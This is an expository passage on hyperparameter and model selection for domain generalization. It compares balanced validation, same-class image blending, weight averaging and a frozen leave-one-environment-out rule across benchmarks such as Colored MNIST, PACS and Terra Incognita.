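Instead of changing the measure, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, change the validation set. They build a balanced one from the training environments in two steps:

1. Train a network to predict which environment an image came from, using the image's label and a learned representation of the image. Since the label is already available, the representation only has to supply what else differs between environments, which on Colored MNIST is colour.
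2. Pair each validation image with the one whose representation is most similar but whose label is different. A red image labelled 1 gets a red partner labelled 0.

If the matching is perfect, colour agrees with the label for one image in each pair and disagrees for the other. The balanced set, built without any data from the test environment, is then an artificial environment in which colour agrees with the label 50% of the time. The colour rule scores 50% on it and the shape rule scores 75%.

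When the reversed environment is hidden, the first step has little information to use. The two training environments are so alike that even the best guess about an image's environment would be right only 55% of the time. Also, only about 1,400 of DomainBed's roughly 9,300 validation images have a colour that disagrees with the label, and the matching reuses them repeatedly, so the balanced set depends heavily on a small share of the images.

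Li and colleagues followed DomainBed's search procedure and reported the effects of balanced validation and balanced training separately. The table gives accuracy in the reversed environment, with DomainBed's oracle results for comparison.

| Method | Pooled validation | Balanced validation | Oracle selection in DomainBed | Balanced training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 30.7 ± 1.1 | 28.7 ± 0.5 | 69.7 ± 1.5 |
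| IRM | 10.2 ± 0.3 | 40.1 ± 5.2 | 58.5 ± 3.3 | 67.6 ± 1.5 |
| V-REx | 10.2 ± 0.0 | 49.9 ± 5.0 | 55.2 ± 4.0 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |

Balanced validation recovered about 60% of IRM's gain from oracle selection and almost 90% of V-REx's. ERM did slightly better with balanced validation than with the oracle, perhaps because balanced validation allowed choosing an earlier checkpoint and DomainBed's oracle did not. On the two easier splits, accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points for these three methods.

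However, selection can only choose among the networks that training produces, and V-REx's 49.9% accuracy is no better than guessing. Balancing the training images as well raised all three methods to nearly 70%, with plain ERM slightly ahead. An invariance penalty can help little once colour no longer predicts the label in training.

The method assumes that a feature is misleading if its link to the label varies between environments. If label noise varied and the agreement between colour and label did not, the first step would recover the digit group instead of the colour. Balancing would then remove shape as a clue, and validation would favour models that use colour. On PACS, where the environments differ mainly in style, the full method scored 84.8%, compared with 85.5% for ERM.

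### Blending images of the same class

Lu and colleagues also build an artificial validation set, but they do it by blending. They take two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ of the same class and form

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde y = y_i = y_j,$$

with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 (here a blending weight, not IRM's penalty weight). Both images have the same label, so the blend has a definite label too, and the experimenter can measure accuracy as usual. They argue that if the test distribution is a mixture of the training distributions in unknown proportions, blended images will resemble it more closely than ordinary validation images with fixed proportions.

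The argument equates mixing distributions with blending images. A mixture of the photo and sketch distributions contains some photographs and some sketches, but a blended image is a photograph with a faint sketch over it. Blending worked better on readings from body-worn sensors than on pictures.

They also assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, which is false in Colored MNIST. In the pooled training data, an image labelled 1 is red with probability 85%. When two images are blended, a rule that uses the colour of the more heavily weighted image is still right 85% of the time, and a rule that uses its digit is right 75% of the time, the same ten-point gap as without blending.

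On PACS, the accuracy of DANN, an existing method that trains features to hide the environment, rose from 82.10% to 82.96% with the blended validation set and a second technique that changes training. The experiment does not show how much of the 0.86-point gain came from selection, and Lu and colleagues call the gain's significance uncertain. The gain was larger on DSADS, a sensor dataset that records 19 activities by eight people, where DANN's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 89.7%. When the two techniques were tested separately on DSADS and another sensor dataset, each raised average accuracy but slightly lowered accuracy in some environments.

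### Borrowing settings and averaging weights

An experimenter could tune a method on a dataset whose test labels are available and use the same settings on a new one. Krueger and colleagues came close to this when they reused IRM's settings for V-REx, but both experiments used the same dataset. The same penalty weight $\lambda$ may have a different effect on another dataset. For instance, if colour agreed with the label for 89% of the images in one Colored MNIST training environment instead of 80%, $\lambda$ would have to be about 65 times larger to penalise the best colour rule equally.

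Weight averaging makes part of the choice less important. SWAD averages checkpoints, so the experimenter does not have to pick one. Ensemble of Averages, by Arpit and colleagues, averages weights within each of several runs and then averages the runs' predictions, so the experimenter does not have to pick a run either.

A simple calculation shows why averaging checkpoints can help. Suppose the weights at checkpoint $t$ late in training are $\bar\theta + \varepsilon_t$, where $\bar\theta$ is a stable centre and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random deviation. If the loss near the centre is roughly quadratic and the deviations of $k$ checkpoints are independent, averaging them divides the expected excess loss by $k$. The real reduction is smaller because the deviations of neighbouring checkpoints are correlated. Averaging still lowers the risk of choosing a checkpoint that does well on the validation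 images by luck and badly elsewhere.

Averaging reduces the differences between networks but does not correct an error they share. On Colored MNIST, ordinary training produces networks that rely on colour, so their average would rely on it too. The experimenter also has to set the learning rate and any penalty weight, and SWAD itself still relies on ordinary validation images.

### A rule frozen before its test

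A selection rule designed by looking at test results on some benchmarks may overfit to those benchmarks. Zaveri guarded against this by developing a rule on two datasets and then testing it, unchanged, on two others.

Zaveri began with PACS and product reviews from four categories, and compared pooled validation with a leave-one-environment-out score that gave equal weight to the mean and the minimum of the accuracies on the omitted environments. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. Zaveri repeated each search of 100 configurations ten times for every hidden environment. The main comparison used particle swarm optimisation, which moves new candidates towards settings that scored well earlier.

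| Dataset | Pooled validation | Leave-one-out score | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 73.5 | 73.4 | −0.12 | −1.03 to 0.83 |
| Product reviews | 83.1 | 82.7 | −0.34 | −0.65 to −0.05 |

The leave-one-out score won five of the ten repetitions on PACS and only one on the reviews, although it needed three times as many training runs per configuration. Replacing particle swarm optimisation with random search did not help. Giving the mean more weight gained 0.31 points on PACS, but the gain came mainly from sketches, only four repetitions were wins, and the loss on the reviews remained.

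For the second part, Zaveri fixed a pool of 64 configurations and measured the test accuracy of all of them on VLCS and OfficeHome. These results led to a rule that combines the two kinds of validation:

1. Keep the 16 configurations with the highest pooled validation accuracy.
2. For each of these, train networks that omit one training environment at a time, and measure their accuracy on the omitted environments.
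3. Choose the configuration with the highest mean accuracy minus standard deviation across the omitted environments, averaged over three random seeds.

Subtracting the standard deviation penalises settings that do well on some omitted environments and badly on others. Zaveri made no further changes to the rule and applied it to the four camera locations of Terra Incognita and to SVIRO, which shows the rear seats of ten car models. Each of these 14 locations and car models served in turn as the test environment.

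| Dataset | Frozen rule minus pooled validation | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | +0.444 | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | −0.251 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | +0.097 | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined difference runs from −0.685 to 0.960 points. The sign of the difference depends on the weighting, because a simple average over the 14 environments is −0.05 points. Individual results ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points on one car model.

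In all 14 cases, the frozen rule chose a configuration with a better leave-one-out score than the one pooled validation chose, but only five of these configurations were more accurate in the test environment. A better score on left-out training environments was therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a new environment.

The rule did better than pooled validation five times and worse three times when it chose a configuration that pooled validation ranked second to eighth, but it did worse all six times when it chose one ranked lower. A version limited to the top eight configurations, which this pattern seemed to favor, averaged 0.37 points below pooled validation when Zaveri later compared ten rules on all four datasets. None of the nine alternatives to pooled validation met the study's criteria for further testing, and the best averaged 0.09 points above pooled validation.

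For each of four datasets, Zaveri applied the selection rule that had done best on the other three. Rules chosen this way averaged 0.43 points below pooled validation.

### Good rankings and poor choices

The full results for VLCS and OfficeHome show how a validation score can rank configurations well and still select a poor one. The table gives the average rank correlation between each score and test accuracy over all 64 configurations. Regret is the difference in test accuracy between the best configuration in the pool and the one the score selects.

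| Validation score | Rank correlation, VLCS | Rank correlation, OfficeHome | Average regret in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.06 |
| Leave-one-out mean minus standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.16 |

The leave-one-out mean ranked the whole pool better than the version that subtracts the standard deviation on both datasets, but the models it chose were almost a point less accurate in the test environment. A criterion can achieve a high correlation mostly by separating settings that barely train from settings that work, but selection depends on how it orders the few best candidates, which differ only slightly.

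Random variation makes those differences hard to measure. When Zaveri trained the same configuration with different seeds, the typical standard deviation of its test accuracy was 2.3 points on Terra Incognita and 1.2 on SVIRO. In 11 of the 14 test environments, the frozen rule's choice beat pooled validation's choice with some seeds and lost with others. The formula for the best of 20 equally good runs implies that a standard deviation of 2.3 points would also give an oracle with perfect measurements about 4.2 points through luck alone.

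The study does not show that pooled and leave-one-out validation are equally good, because Zaveri did not design it to establish equivalence and the interval includes a gain of almost a point. All the image experiments trained the same network, a ResNet-18 with most of its layers frozen, for only 200 steps. Balanced accuracy on Terra Incognita was between 20% and 31%, so the results may not hold for fully trained networks.

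The networks also had no invariance penalty, and the configurations differed in settings such as the learning rate and the amount of regularisation. The experiment therefore does not test whether omitted environments help to choose IRM's $\lambda$ when enough training environments remain. Unlike Colored MNIST, none of the datasets was built to reverse a correlation, which is the case where pooled validation fails most badly.
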